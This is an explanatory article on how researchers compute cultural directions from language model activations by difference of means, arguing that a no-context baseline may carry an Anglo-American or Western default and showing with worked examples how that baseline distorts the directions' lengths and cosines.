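# The neutral baseline in extracting cultural directions from language models

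## What is a cultural direction, and what is subtracted to get it?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of writing to continue text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). As it processes a passage, it computes a long list of numbers for each token that later steps of the computation use. A cultural direction is a list of the same length meant to represent one culture, such as Turkish or Japanese. Researchers compute it by averaging the model's internal numbers over many texts or prompts about that culture and subtracting a second average, the baseline. They can use the direction to study how the model represents the culture, or to push its answers towards that culture without naming it in the prompt.

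The first average is fairly straightforward. The baseline is a matter of choice, and for culture the choice is harder than for most concepts.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first looks up each token in a learned table and so turns it into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer then works out an update from the vectors of that token and of the tokens before it, and adds the update to what is already there. In symbols:

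$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + g^{(j)}\big(h_1^{(j-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(j-1)}\big)$$

The left-hand side is the vector of token $i$ after layer $j$, and $g^{(j)}$ is what layer $j$ computes. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. An activation is the state of this stream at one layer and one token. It is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

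There is no particular reason to expect the 300th of those numbers to represent "Turkish". Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space, on the hypothesis that models represent many recognisable concepts as directions. The evidence for this hypothesis is good, but it does not guarantee that any given concept has its own direction.

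### The difference of means

The usual recipe needs two sets of texts: a set $P$ that shows the concept and a set $N$ that does not. The researcher runs both through the model, records an activation $h(x)$ for each text $x$ at a chosen layer, averages within each set, and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Averaging over enough prompts removes details specific to individual prompts, such as a wedding in one prompt in $P$ and a bus in another. The direction still includes whatever all of $P$ has in common and $N$ lacks, whether or not the researcher wanted it.

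*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the unwanted part small by using 100 pairs of short sentences that differ only in the last word ("a person is happy", "a person is sad"). It uses the activation of that word. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the same subtraction to 53 persona traits, averaging activations over all the tokens of a model's own responses. One set of responses is generated with an instruction to show the trait, and the other with a contrary instruction.

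*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) extracts culture directions from Gemma2-9b-it, a chat model with 9 billion parameters. Its set $P$ contains questions preceded by a statement such as "I live in Turkey", and its set $N$ contains control prompts with no cultural context. The culture direction for Turkey is the average over $P$ (the culture mean) minus the average over $N$ (the baseline). A no-context prompt is one that names no country or culture, and the marking cue is the words that do name one. The cue is a possible nuisance. Only the prompts in $P$ have a speaker who says where they live, so the difference may reflect the presence of that statement as well as the country.

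### Reading and steering

Researchers use a direction in two ways. One is reading, which means measuring how far an activation $h$ lies along a direction $v$. The projection, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, gives that distance. Cosine similarity, $h \cdot v / (\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert)$, ignores the lengths of the two vectors and compares only where they point. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It can also compare one direction with another. In spaces with this many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For UniAR, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates both text and images, Zeng and colleagues put the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions at 0.016, so even a value of 0.1 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

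Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The size of $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets which way the push goes. Zeng and colleagues built a direction from colloquial and formal sentences and then asked for an email inviting a friend to dinner. The email opened with "Hey" at $\alpha = -16$, and with "Dear" and the conventions of a letter at $\alpha = +16$. Across their three models (UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid), the effect on text peaked at about 0.4 of the range of strengths they tried. Fluency had already dropped to roughly three quarters of its unsteered level by then, and it collapsed at higher strengths.

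### Why subtract anything

The culture mean alone does not isolate a cultural direction. The average activation over many Turkish prompts contains whatever those prompts share, including features that are not specific to Turkish culture.

Activations share a great deal that has nothing to do with Turkey, and they cluster far from zero. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) models each activation as the sum of some amount of the concept, an offset common to every activation in the model, and noise specific to the text. Averaging removes the noise and keeps the concept, but also leaves the offset.

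The offset is large. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, computed the average activation of each of the 1,000 most common tokens in Gemma-2-2B. At layer 14, the centre of these averages is 114.5 units from zero, while the typical token average is only 72.3 units from the centre. In UniAR's middle layers, Zeng and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.75 between the activations of two random text tokens. Activations for groups of people also point in similar directions. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), activations for 169 demographic groups in a 32-layer language model scored 0.950 for alignment, where 0 means random orientation and 1 means identical direction.

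Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and listed the five vocabulary items closest to each average. All three lists were the same: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense", "fateful". After they subtracted the average activation over a sample of general training text, which they call mean-centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph". The subtraction also helped when they used vectors to steer GPT-J-6B towards simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital. At layer 15, accuracy over six tasks was 29.2% without the subtraction and 45.7% with it, though the gain did not appear at every layer.

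Any difference of two means removes a constant offset, because the offset is in both and cancels. In an invented example, each activation consists of two numbers, the offset and the weight a text gives to deference to elders. Turkish prompts average (10, 3) and baseline prompts average (10, 1). These averages look nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting the baseline leaves only the difference in deference, (0, 2). A different baseline that averages (10, 4) also removes the offset, but leaves (0, −1), which points the opposite way. The offset is therefore a reason to subtract some baseline, but it doesn't help in choosing which one.

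### A concept without an opposite

For some concepts, the choice of what to subtract hardly matters. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), a study of GPT, Gemini and Llama models, grades its prompts as very polite, neutral and very rude. A neutral prompt is easy to picture because it is a request without courtesies or insults. To get a politeness direction, a researcher can subtract rude from polite. Subtracting neutral from polite should give a shorter vector in much the same direction, at least if the model represents tone as a single scale.

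Turkish culture has no opposite. Neither Greek nor American culture is one, and "not Turkish" describes most of the world. Story genres also lack opposites, and Jorgensen and colleagues chose genre as a test because the older method of setting a word against its opposite ("Love" against "Hate") doesn't work there. Culture also has no obvious neutral point. A text can be neither polite nor rude, but it is much less clear what a text with no culture in it would look like, since its names, meals and forms of address have to come from somewhere.

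Some researchers supply the missing poles themselves. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces cultures with two axes of values, one from Traditional to Secular-Rational and one from Survival to Self-Expression. It pairs the same dilemma with two options, one for each end of an axis, and mentions no countries. The subtraction is clean, but it gives a direction for a value rather than a culture. To get a direction for Turkey, one has to decide where Turkey sits on each axis, and the result omits anything the axes don't cover, such as Turkish food or first names.

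*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses the model Phi-4 and constructs an opposite for each country. It contrasts prompts of the form "Answer as someone from [country] who values [trait]" with prompts for "someone with the opposite values". In this example, the second prompt drops the country as well as reversing the value, so the difference mixes the effect of being from the country with the effect of holding the value.

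The no-context prompt needs neither a theory of values nor an invented opposite, which is probably much of its appeal. Another candidate baseline is the grand mean, the average of all the culture means with each culture counted equally. Subtracting any of these baselines removes the offset, but each contrasts "Turkish" with something different.

### Countries and languages as stand-ins

Whatever the baseline, the culture mean has a weakness, because it comes from prompts that only approximate a culture. Veselovsky and colleagues define culture as the beliefs, values, traditions and practices of a specific group of people. No prompt contains all of that, so studies either name a country in the prompt or write it in a particular language.

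*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) gives some idea of how well a country substitutes for a culture. A simple classifier used the activations of Gemma-2-9B to predict which of 22 countries a statement about customs belonged to. It scored 53.2% (macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all the countries equally), while guessing would score 4.5%, so the activations do contain information about the country. A perfect score is out of reach because many statements labelled with one country, such as "tea is popular", are true of several. England, Scotland, Ireland and the UK also share internal features. A country mean therefore includes much that applies to neighbouring countries too. It also blends groups within the country, such as French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians.

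Language is the looser substitute, since some twenty countries share Spanish, and Veselovsky and colleagues themselves call it a "noisy proxy". *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) computed one direction per language and applied it to every region that shares the language. This did not reliably improve performance on questions about local culture at the layers it tested. In Qwen3-32B, some language-region pairs improved strongly while others got worse.

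Still, a language direction carries some culture. Zeng and colleagues made one from 100 parallel English and French translations and used it to steer image generation. Steering towards French gave houses mansard roofs and turned breakfasts into pastries, while steering towards English gave houses vinyl siding and a garage. The sentences meant the same in both languages, so the model must have associated the scenery with the language itself. But the language and culture directions are not identical. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) found that the angle between its English steering vector and its local-culture steering vector gets closer to a right angle in deeper layers. That would fit Veselovsky and colleagues' result in Gemma2-9b-it, where a vector made by subtracting English prompts from their translations steered answers less effectively than one made from prompts that state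 the country.

### Marked and unmarked

A no-context prompt is like what linguists call an unmarked form. In English, the plural "cats" is marked by its ending, while the singular "cat" is unmarked. The unmarked form still has a meaning that speakers take as given, since "a cat" means one cat even without an ending to show number.

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, trace how scholars extended the distinction between marked and unmarked from grammar to social groups. American texts typically mention a person's race when the person is Black or Asian but not when the person is White, and "man" has long been the default for gender. Their method is a kind of subtraction that uses words instead of activations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote descriptions of, for example, an Asian woman, and the method keeps the words that distinguish these both from descriptions of White people and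 from descriptions of men. Cheng and colleagues name their reference groups, defend the choice, and add that a different setting might call for different defaults.

A researcher who subtracts a no-context prompt names no reference group, so the reference is the unmarked default, meaning whatever the model assumes when nobody specifies a culture. Veselovsky and colleagues give a small example. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers orange, the usual colour in English-speaking countries. Asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answers green. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports similar evidence on a larger scale. With no culture named, the answers of eight models, taken together, were closer to the United States than to any of the other five countries compared.

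If such prompts supply the baseline, the directions for Japan, Turkey and Bangladesh may well each measure how far that country is from America. If the "neutral" prompt already reflects a culture, what do cultural directions describe, and what are they still useful for?

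## Is a language model's unmarked default Anglo-American?

Most of the evidence comes from models' outputs, not their activations. Researchers leave the culture out of a prompt and check whose answers the model's answers most resemble. They have done this with opinion surveys, word associations and pictures, and the closest country is not always the same.

### A map of national values

The Inglehart-Welzel map places each country according to its people's average answers to ten survey questions about topics such as happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Both axes come from principal component analysis,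 a method that finds the weighted combinations of answers that vary most. Applying the same weights to a language model's ten answers places the model on the same map.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on the map among 107 countries and territories. The 2024 journal version includes GPT-4o. Each prompt opened with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", then gave the question and the permitted answers. Nine variants swapped in phrases such as "typical person" and "world citizen". They averaged each model's position over all ten wordings, except for GPT-3, for which they had only the first.

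All five models were on the self-expression side. GPT-4o was nearest to Finland (0.20 map units) and Andorra (0.21), and farthest from Jordan (4.10). GPT-3.5-turbo was nearest to Sweden and GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands, while GPT-4's three closest countries were Australia, Iceland and New Zealand. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom was among the three closest for any of these four models. Tao and colleagues say the models resemble English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but by these distances Protestant Europe is the better match.

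Taken literally, the prompt is a request for the average of humanity, and the average person does not answer surveys the way Finns do, so the result is good evidence of a skew. But it shows how the model represents a typical person, which may differ from the default it applies when a user simply asks a question.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models and 88 countries. Two models, Llama3.1-8B and the Arabic-oriented AceGPT-7B, refused at least one question outright and so have no position. The other ten came out as follows:

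| Model | Developed in | Self-expression | Secular-rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | US | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi3-Mini | US | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
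| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

All ten models are in the self-expression half of the map, and their average is only 0.39 units from the GPT position that Nguyen and Ahmad take from the earlier study. But GPT-4o-mini and Gemma2-2B are 6.4 units apart, farther than GPT-4o is from Jordan in Tao and colleagues' results. The two smaller Qwen models are so far up the secular axis that they fall outside the plotted map. The self-expression half is also large enough to include both Uruguay and the Netherlands.

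### Models developed in China

The four Chinese-developed models in the table are no less self-expressive than the American ones, and other surveys of Chinese models have found similar results. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025; WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) compares models' answers with American and Chinese survey results, using a score that is lower when the answers are closer. With English prompts and no culture named, DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.5 against the United States and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 76.25, while GPT-5 scored about the same, at 76.75. One other model was unexpectedly closer to China.

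In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, none of the eight models aligned strongly with China, although two were Chinese. However, DeepSeek-V3 did not align strongly with any of the study's six countries, so the two papers' results for this model conflict.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It scores models on Hofstede's dimensions, a set of scales for comparing national cultures. Qwen's results were close to China's on every dimension. DeepSeek's results differed from China's, as it resembled the American models in its low acceptance of unequal power and scored highest of all the models on indulgence. So Qwen models look Chinese on debate statements but self-expressive on survey questions. The two studies may have used different versions of Qwen, but the choice of test seems likely to matter at least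 as much as where the developer is based.

### Giving the average human being a job

A prompt can leave out the person's country but still specify something else about them, such as their occupation. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) kept Tao and colleagues' ten questions but changed the opening to "You are an average human being working as an accountant", and did the same for 233 other occupations. They averaged the positions over five open-weight models: Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS.

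Most fields of work stayed on the self-expression side of the map, with the densest cluster around Protestant Europe. Design and counselling were far towards the self-expression end. Accounting, insurance and cybersecurity moved up the secular axis towards the Confucian region, which covers much of East Asia, and pastors moved down towards Latin America. Hardly any occupation came close to the African-Islamic region, and those that moved towards it were mostly jobs like police officer, soldier and judge.

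The map separates the English-speaking countries from the rest of the West. Religion and theology was the field closest to the English-speaking region. If the default were specifically Anglo-American, we would expect the dense cluster to be in that region, but it is elsewhere.

No survey of real accountants or pastors supports these positions, and ChatGPT helped compile the list of occupations, so the positions show only what the models associate with each job. They are still relevant to baselines because even a no-context prompt has to be about something. If an occupation can move a model's answers, a baseline built from questions about office work may differ from one built from questions about church.

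### Word associations

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested word associations, which are closer to habit than the opinions that surveys collect. People everywhere tend to answer "red" with "blue" or "colour", but British respondents also say "anger" (from "seeing red") and Australians say "bureaucracy" (from "red tape").

The human data come from a large online project with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, Oceania and China. Dai and colleagues took 881 cue words shared by all four groups and had the models continue a sentence saying that when the cue is mentioned, people often associate it with the following words. They ranked the candidate words by the probability the model assigned them. A model's score for a group is the share of that group's associations found among the model's top 20 words, with more weight on the most common associations.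 A score of 100 would mean that the top 20 contained all of the group's associations.

Llama3.1-8B scored 42.5 for the United States, 35.9 for the United Kingdom, 33.7 for Oceania and 24.0 for China. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B, which was developed in China, followed the same order, at 35.9, 30.0, 28.4 and 24.1. Qwen was no better than Llama at matching Chinese associations and was worse at matching those of the English-speaking groups. For words about values and cognition, however, Qwen leaned more towards Chinese associations and Llama more towards English ones.

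This is the most direct evidence so far for an American default, but it has two weaknesses. The groups differed a lot in size before the researchers trimmed the lists to equal length, and a larger group gives a less noisy ranking, which may be easier to match. The test also included only three English-speaking groups and one Chinese group, so it can't show whether Dutch or Finnish associations would have matched as well as American ones.

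### What goes without saying

Researchers also look for a default through markedness, by examining which groups the model treats as needing a description rather than which country its answers resemble.

Cheng and colleagues compared the words in 2,700 descriptions covering five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. For each word they computed a weighted log-odds ratio, which measures how much more likely the word is in one group's descriptions than in another's after allowing for how common it is overall. Because they chose the reference groups in advance, the method can show how descriptions of other groups differ from an assumed default, but it can't identify the default.

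A test on CLIP comes closer to discovering an unmarked default. CLIP is a model that turns images and captions into vectors and scores how well an image and a caption match by the cosine between their vectors. The test checks whether a photograph of a white person matches "a photo of a person" better than "a photo of a white person", and repeats the comparison for other groups. If the plain caption wins more often for white faces, then white is CLIP's unmarked default. Wolfe and Caliskan found this pattern for white faces and for male faces in 2022.

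Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, found that markedness in CLIP was similar for one set of artificial faces and two sets of real photographs. Among the artificial faces, which differed only in controlled ways, the plain caption alone fitted Asian women best and Black men worst. This is compatible with Wolfe and Caliskan's finding, because a face can fit "a person" well and still fit a more specific caption better. But it shows that being unmarked and being closest to the neutral prompt are separate properties, and the second is the relevant one for a baseline vector. Hausladen and colleagues handled a similar problem by subtracting each face's fit to the plain caption from its fit to captions with a trait, such as "a photo of a friendly person".

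Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, examined the defaults of two image generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. The study generated 3,200 pictures from the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". An automatic classifier labelled 96.4% of the people white. The two systems had opposite defaults for gender, since 93.7% of Gemini's people were women and 70.6% of GPT's were men. Race was stable across the near-synonymous prompts, but gender varied. For GPT, "a human being" produced men 99.2% of the time, while "someone" produced women 72.5% of the time. The race result does not identify a country, because a white face could be Finnish or Argentine as well as American.

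Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, did compare countries, and they did so in text. Commercial image generators first pass the user's prompt to a language model, which rewrites it in more detail. The researchers wrote 280 English prompts with no country, such as "a living room", and versions that specify one of 31 combinations of place and language, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E-3, Imagen-4 and GPT-Image-1.5, turned each into a vector $e$ that represents its meaning, and measured how far the version with a country had moved from the version without:

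$$\text{markedness} = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{no country}},\, e_{\text{country}})$$

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, meaning that adding "in the United States" changed the rewritten prompt less than adding any other place did. The United Kingdom came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, and then Germany.

Language could explain part of this, because the American and British prompts were in English, like the baseline, while the German ones were in German. It can't explain all of it, because Australia and India also had English prompts and were more marked than Germany. Finland with Finnish prompts was the most marked, at up to 0.47, because the rewriting models added snow, pines and birches to prompts about advertising and politics. Finland's scenery is therefore the furthest from the default, even though GPT-4o's default values resemble Finland's more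 than any other country's.

### How stable is the default?

Nguyen and Ahmad's main purpose was to find out how much of a model's position is noise. They asked each question again with different random seeds and with 30 wordings of the instructions, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question they then computed a ratio:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

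The numerator is the variation within one model across seeds and wordings, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the variation between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. Asking about "the role of God" instead of "how important is God" also clearly changed how stable the answers were.

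These problems seriously weaken claims that one model is more Western than another, but they are less damaging to the claim that models share a Western default. The ratio compares noise with the differences between models, so it would be enormous if every model had exactly the same default, even though that default would be real. The effect of tone was also systematic, since on average both the friendly and the combative wording pushed models further towards self-expression and secular values.

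Refusals are harder to dismiss. Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in any wording, and AceGPT-7B refused the one on national pride. Those questions account for much of the separation between countries on the map, so the models that could be placed on it are partly the ones whose developers trained them to be less cautious. Asking for only a number also differs from ordinary use, where a model can hedge or explain.

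Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, and English itself may bring out Western answers. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* compares English and Chinese prompts that name no culture. Summed over its models, the distance to China fell from 1,349.75 with English prompts to 1,145.25 with Chinese prompts. Even with Chinese prompts, though, the answers were closer to the United States, at a distance of 867.75.

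### A nation, an assistant or an educated reader?

The default might reflect the assistant's character rather than any country's culture. Developers train chat models on human ratings of their answers, which tends to produce a polite, tolerant character that would score high on self-expression. Tao and colleagues suggest that such training may explain why GPT-3.5-turbo was much more secular than GPT-3. But GPT-3 was already on the self-expression side without it. Dai and colleagues also report testing the base versions of Llama and Qwen, which should mean versions without chat training, and these showed the American lean in word associations. So the assistant's character probably contributes to the default but isn't its only source.

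It is harder to rule out that the default reflects educated people who write online. Nguyen and Ahmad cite earlier findings that models' opinions resemble those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. The map studies all compare models with national averages, but a graduate in Amman might well be closer to GPT-4o than the average Jordanian is, and a graduate in Ohio closer than the average American. Comparing models with graduates and non-graduates in each country would help separate class from nationality, but none of these studies does so.

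### Western, English-speaking or American?

These three words make different claims, and the evidence does not support them equally.

For values, "Western" is the best supported description of the default, and northern Europe is the closest match. This Western lean appears in American, European and Chinese models, and it persists across changes of wording, tone and occupation. Studies that report an American default in values compare only a few countries, and if the only options are the United States and China, a model with Dutch values will look American.

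For words and everyday scenes, "American" has much better support. Urman and colleagues compared 31 contexts, including Germany, Switzerland and Finland, and found that the United States was the closest to the default. The United Kingdom came second both there and in the word associations, so "Anglo-American" is a fair description in these areas. "English-speaking" is the weakest of the three labels, because Australia and India were more marked than Germany, and occupational prompts did not cluster in the English-speaking region of the values map.

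None of these studies tested Gemma2-9b-it, the model from which Veselovsky and colleagues extracted their culture directions. The smaller Gemma2-2B scored lowest on self-expression of the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested, so it would be risky to assume that Gemma's default is as Western as GPT-4o's.

A culture direction uses the model's own version of a culture, which can be far from the real one. Tao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer as an average person born and living in each country. For Jordan, this brought the answers to within 0.36 units of real Jordanians. For Finland, it increased the distance from real Finns from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's default is therefore almost identical to the real Finland, but at least 2.2 units from its idea of Finland and at least 3.7 from its idea of Jordan. The default is still closer to its idea of Finland than to its idea of Jordan, but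 the imbalance is much smaller than a comparison with the real countries would suggest.

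## What does a culturally loaded baseline do to the directions?

A culturally loaded baseline adds the same vector to every culture's direction. To see this, write $m_c$ for the culture mean of culture $c$, $g$ for the grand mean and $b$ for the baseline:

$$m_c - b = (m_c - g) + (g - b)$$

The right-hand side only subtracts $g$ and adds it back, so the equation holds for any model, layer and baseline. The first bracket is the difference between culture $c$ and the average of the cultures in the study. The second bracket is the shared component, which doesn't depend on $c$ and is therefore the same for Turkey, Japan and Bangladesh.

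The ideal baseline would contain only the offset that Jorgensen and colleagues wanted to remove. A baseline from a no-context prompt also contains the cultural content the model defaults to when no culture is named, so subtracting it removes both from every culture's vector.

The identity also shows how much of the directions the shared component makes up. Averaged over $K$ cultures, the squared lengths satisfy

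$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \lVert m_c - b\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \lVert m_c - g\rVert^2 + \lVert g - b\rVert^2$$

The cross terms cancel because the differences from the grand mean $g$ sum to zero. The grand mean therefore gives the smallest average squared length, and any other baseline increases that average by the squared length of the shared component.

### Four invented cultures

In this invented example, an activation has only three numbers. The first two represent cultural content, such as how bluntly people speak and how much they defer to elders. The third represents the marking cue, and is 1 if the prompt names a culture and 0 if it doesn't. Culture A is the home culture, whose content is the model's unmarked default, so the no-context baseline is A's content without the cue, $b = (3, 1, 0)$. The grand mean is $g = (0, 0, 1)$.

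| Culture | Culture mean | Minus no-context baseline | Length | Minus grand mean | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | (3, 1, 0) | 3.2 |
| B | (−1, 2, 1) | (−4, 1, 1) | 4.2 | (−1, 2, 0) | 2.2 |
| C | (−1, −2, 1) | (−4, −3, 1) | 5.1 | (−1, −2, 0) | 2.2 |
| D | (−1, −1, 1) | (−4, −2, 1) | 4.6 | (−1, −1, 0) | 1.4 |

The shared component is $g - b = (-3, -1, 1)$, which means "less of A's content, and a culture has been named". The directions in the third column have an average squared length of 16.5, and the shared component accounts for 11 of that. By this measure, two thirds of their content is the same for all four cultures.

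### The home culture shrinks to the marking cue

With the no-context baseline, A's direction is (0, 0, 1). It encodes only that the prompt named a culture, and nothing specific to A. Adding it to the activations therefore pushes the model towards representing that a culture was mentioned, without pushing it towards A in particular.

The researcher can at least see from the short length that little is left. Many studies lose this information by scaling every direction to length one before steering, as Said and Shock (2026) do in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*. This problem shouldn't arise for their directions, which are for four African countries. But an American direction made the same way would be a small remnant scaled up to the length of the others. In a real model, the remnant would also contain sampling noise, because averages over a limited number of prompts never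 cancel perfectly.

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, provide the closest evidence from real models. They built 9,261 scenarios about social norms in 75 countries, such as what a host should do with a wrapped birthday present. They gave the scenarios to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B with and without a sentence naming the country, and recorded the activation at the token where the answer starts. Naming the United States moved this activation least in all three models. Naming the other English-speaking countries also moved it less than naming most countries did.

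Their results on the models' answers agree. When the prompts didn't name a country, the models' free-form advice matched the documented norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than it matched those of other countries. So "English-speaking" seems to describe the default better for advice about everyday behaviour than for survey values or scenery. All the prompts were in English, which may have contributed to this result.

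This measurement differs slightly from the length of a culture direction. Arif and colleagues measured the size of the shift in each scenario and averaged those sizes. A culture direction is the average of the shifts themselves, so it is shorter when the shifts point different ways and partly cancel. The two measures could therefore rank countries somewhat differently.

### Length measures distance from the default

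The length of $m_c - b$ is the distance between the culture mean and the baseline. If the baseline is the unmarked default, a long direction means that the culture is far from the default. It does not mean that the model represents the culture strongly or that the culture is unusually distinctive, because the length also depends on the choice of baseline. In the example, A has the shortest direction with the no-context baseline and the longest with the grand mean, although A's mean is the same in both cases.

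Distance from the default can still be useful. In Arif and colleagues' data, the further naming a country moved the activation, the more it tended to improve the model's advice for that country. The rank correlation across the 75 countries was 0.56 for Llama, 0.49 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen. Without the English-speaking countries it was still 0.46, 0.40 and 0.59, so the pattern isn't just a contrast between those countries and everyone else. A rare country name might move the activation further than a common one, whatever the country's norms, but it isn't obvious why a shift caused by rarity would improve the advice.

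Length also affects steering. If a researcher adds the same multiple of each unscaled direction, the push towards C in the example is about five times as large as the push towards A. Comparing how steerable the cultures are would then partly measure how far each is from the default.

Personality steering can also have less effect on traits that a model already shows by default. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports that nine traits of a competent assistant, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were already strong in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b without steering. At the highest steering strength, their scores rose by an average of only 3.78 points out of 100 in Qwen and 2.42 in gpt-oss, compared with 21.36 and 11.30 for general traits such as sarcasm and optimism. The mechanism is probably different, though, because those vectors contrast two opposite instructions instead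 of using the default as the baseline. A trait that already scores above 70 also has limited room to rise. A weak effect from steering towards the home culture could also come from this limit, so it wouldn't by itself show that the baseline was the cause.

### The other cultures look alike

B and C disagree completely on the second content coordinate, yet the cosine between their directions rises from −0.60 with the grand mean as baseline to 0.65 with the no-context baseline. The average cosine over the three pairs that don't involve A rises from 0.01 to 0.80. The cosines rise because the other three cultures all differ from A on the first coordinate, and this shared difference outweighs the differences among them.

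The shared component has two ingredients in this example, A's content and the marking cue, and each can make directions look alike. Changing the baseline one ingredient at a time separates their effects:

| Baseline | Direction for B | Direction for C | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand mean (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 2, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | −0.60 |
| No cue, average content (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 2, 1) | (−1, −2, 1) | −0.33 |
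| Cue, A's content (3, 1, 1) | (−4, 1, 0) | (−4, −3, 0) | 0.63 |
| No cue, A's content (3, 1, 0) | (−4, 1, 1) | (−4, −3, 1) | 0.65 |

In this example, A's content causes nearly all of the distortion. This depends on the invented numbers, and a stronger cue could easily become the main source instead. If the cue coordinate were 5 instead of 1, a no-context baseline with perfectly average content would still give B and C a cosine of 0.73.

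High cosines between culture directions are therefore weak evidence of an Anglo-American baseline. The directions' lengths are more informative, because a loaded baseline shortens the directions of nearby cultures and lengthens those of distant ones, while the cue of naming any country adds the same amount to every squared length. A researcher can also look for a "non-American" direction in a real model, separate from the effect of that cue.

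Naming a country may also change how a model frames its advice. When Arif and colleagues named a country and added a false statement about its norms, Llama presented its advice as the custom of that country in 97.3% of answers, Gemma in 98.4% and Qwen in 93.1%. The false statement probably encouraged this, since it was itself a claim about how people behave. But if naming a country generally prompts a model to explain local customs, culture directions built against a no-context baseline will include that tendency. A Turkish direction could then make a model describe Turkish customs when the researcher wanted it to answer as a Turkish person would.

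### Reading for one culture picks up others

Suppose a researcher computes B's direction with the no-context baseline and uses it to detect texts about B, flagging any text that scores higher than a no-context prompt. A typical text about B scores 4.2 units above that prompt, one about C scores 3.3 above, and one about A only 0.2. The detector distinguishes A from everything else quite well, but it isn't much use for telling B from C.

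With the grand mean as both the baseline and the zero point, the same text about B scores 2.2 and the text about C scores −1.3. The signal for B is smaller, but the score for C is now negative.

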